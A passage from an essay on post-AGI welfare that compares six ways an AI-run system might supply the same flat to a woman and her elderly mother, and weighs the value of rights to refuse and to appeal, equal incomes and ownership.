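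Governments could try to satisfy both explanations by giving every citizen a share in the AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues mention capital ownership as one way people might still benefit from growth. A dividend is a return on the shareholder's own property, so she has less reason to feel she owes anybody. The first generation might still feel that the shares were a gift.

Calling support a right achieves little if only the provider can enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to draft and interpret laws so complicated that people can't deal with the legal system without help. Someone whose payment stopped would then have to ask one AI system whether another had broken the law. If the same provider owned both, her right to support would depend on its good will, as a gift does.

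### The same flat, supplied in six ways

Suppose a woman needs a home for herself and her elderly mother. In every version of this example, she gets the same ground-floor, two-bedroom flat ten minutes from her sister. The system can provide it free, either by assigning it to her or by letting her choose it from a list, or it can pay her the same income as everyone else and let her buy it. In each case, she may or may not have the right to refuse and to appeal.

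| How she gets the flat | Without refusal or appeal | With both |
|---|---|---|
| The system assigns it | She depends on the system being right | She can turn it down without giving a reason |
| She picks it from a list | Whoever writes the list limits her choice | She can reject the whole list and ask for another |
| She buys it with an equal income | She chooses freely, but the income could stop | She chooses freely and can challenge a missed payment |

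If the system assigns the flat, it may well choose better than she would have. But her mother might dread that street because of something that happened there, and might never have told anyone. The system might work this out, which would be unsettling. With a right to refuse, the two women could turn the flat down even if the system hadn't worked it out, and the mother could keep her secret.

A list of twenty homes can look more respectful without giving the woman a real choice, because the system could fill it with nineteen bad ones. She would "choose" the flat it had already picked, much as villagers approve a project that a charity has already planned. The right to reject the whole list makes this trick pointless, because she can keep refusing until the system offers homes she might really want.

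Suppose everyone gets $3,000 a month and the flat costs $1,000 a month to buy. She could choose a smaller one with one bathroom for $700 and spend the other $300 on a loom, without having to explain her choice to anyone. She would also eventually own the flat, which would matter to the displaced Colombian men who thought of a dignified home as land of their own.

Prices would help with scarce homes too. If 1,000 households want 100 homes by a lake, a system that assigns the homes has to turn away 900 households, and each may wonder why it was rejected. If the homes are for sale, the price rises until only 100 households are still willing to pay. With equal incomes and no savings, those would be the households that cared most about the lake, not the richest. The other 900 would be disappointed, but nobody would have judged them less deserving. However, equal incomes would not be enough for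 households with greater needs. If the woman's mother used a wheelchair, they would need wider rooms and a larger payment, and somebody would have to assess their claim.

The right to refuse is worth little without a decent alternative. If a woman who turns down an offer of housing would have to sleep in a dormitory, she is hardly freer than mothers who let a charity film their children because they hoped for help. She needs to be able to stay where she is, or somewhere as good, until the next offer.

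An appeal deals with a different problem, such as the system offering her one bedroom because its records wrongly show her mother living elsewhere. Somebody independent must be able to hear her case and change the result, unlike the bank in Jordan that sent refugees back to UNHCR. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) compares what an AI agent can do with what governing institutions can verify and respond to in time. A human panel can easily verify where her mother lives, but it would struggle to verify a claim that the whole city will run better if the two women live across town. Appeals would therefore work well against factual mistakes but badly against the system's reasoning, which is a good reason to let people refuse without having to win an argument first.

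*Post-AGI Economies* also defines a "non-fungible autonomy right" as one whose contribution to a person's welfare can't be replaced by a change in goods alone. If the right to refuse is like that, the system can't make up for its absence with a bigger kitchen. This is a definition rather than a finding, and people would probably differ on whether the right to refuse fits it. A woman whom soldiers had once forced out of her home might not give up the right for any home, however grand, while another woman might happily trade it for a garden.

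Most people would probably find the equal income with a right of appeal the most respectful of the six, and the assigned flat without any rights the least. The order in between is less clear. An assigned flat that the recipient could refuse, and that nobody could later take away, might well feel better than an income that could stop next month. Some people would rather not compare twenty homes. They could ask the system to pick one, and its pick would be advice rather than an assignment as long as they could still refuse it.

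But in all six versions, the flat is finished before she arrives. Mosel and Holloway report that people displaced from Marawi wanted to take an active part in rebuilding. A superintelligence could give her an active part too, by leaving some of the building work to her.
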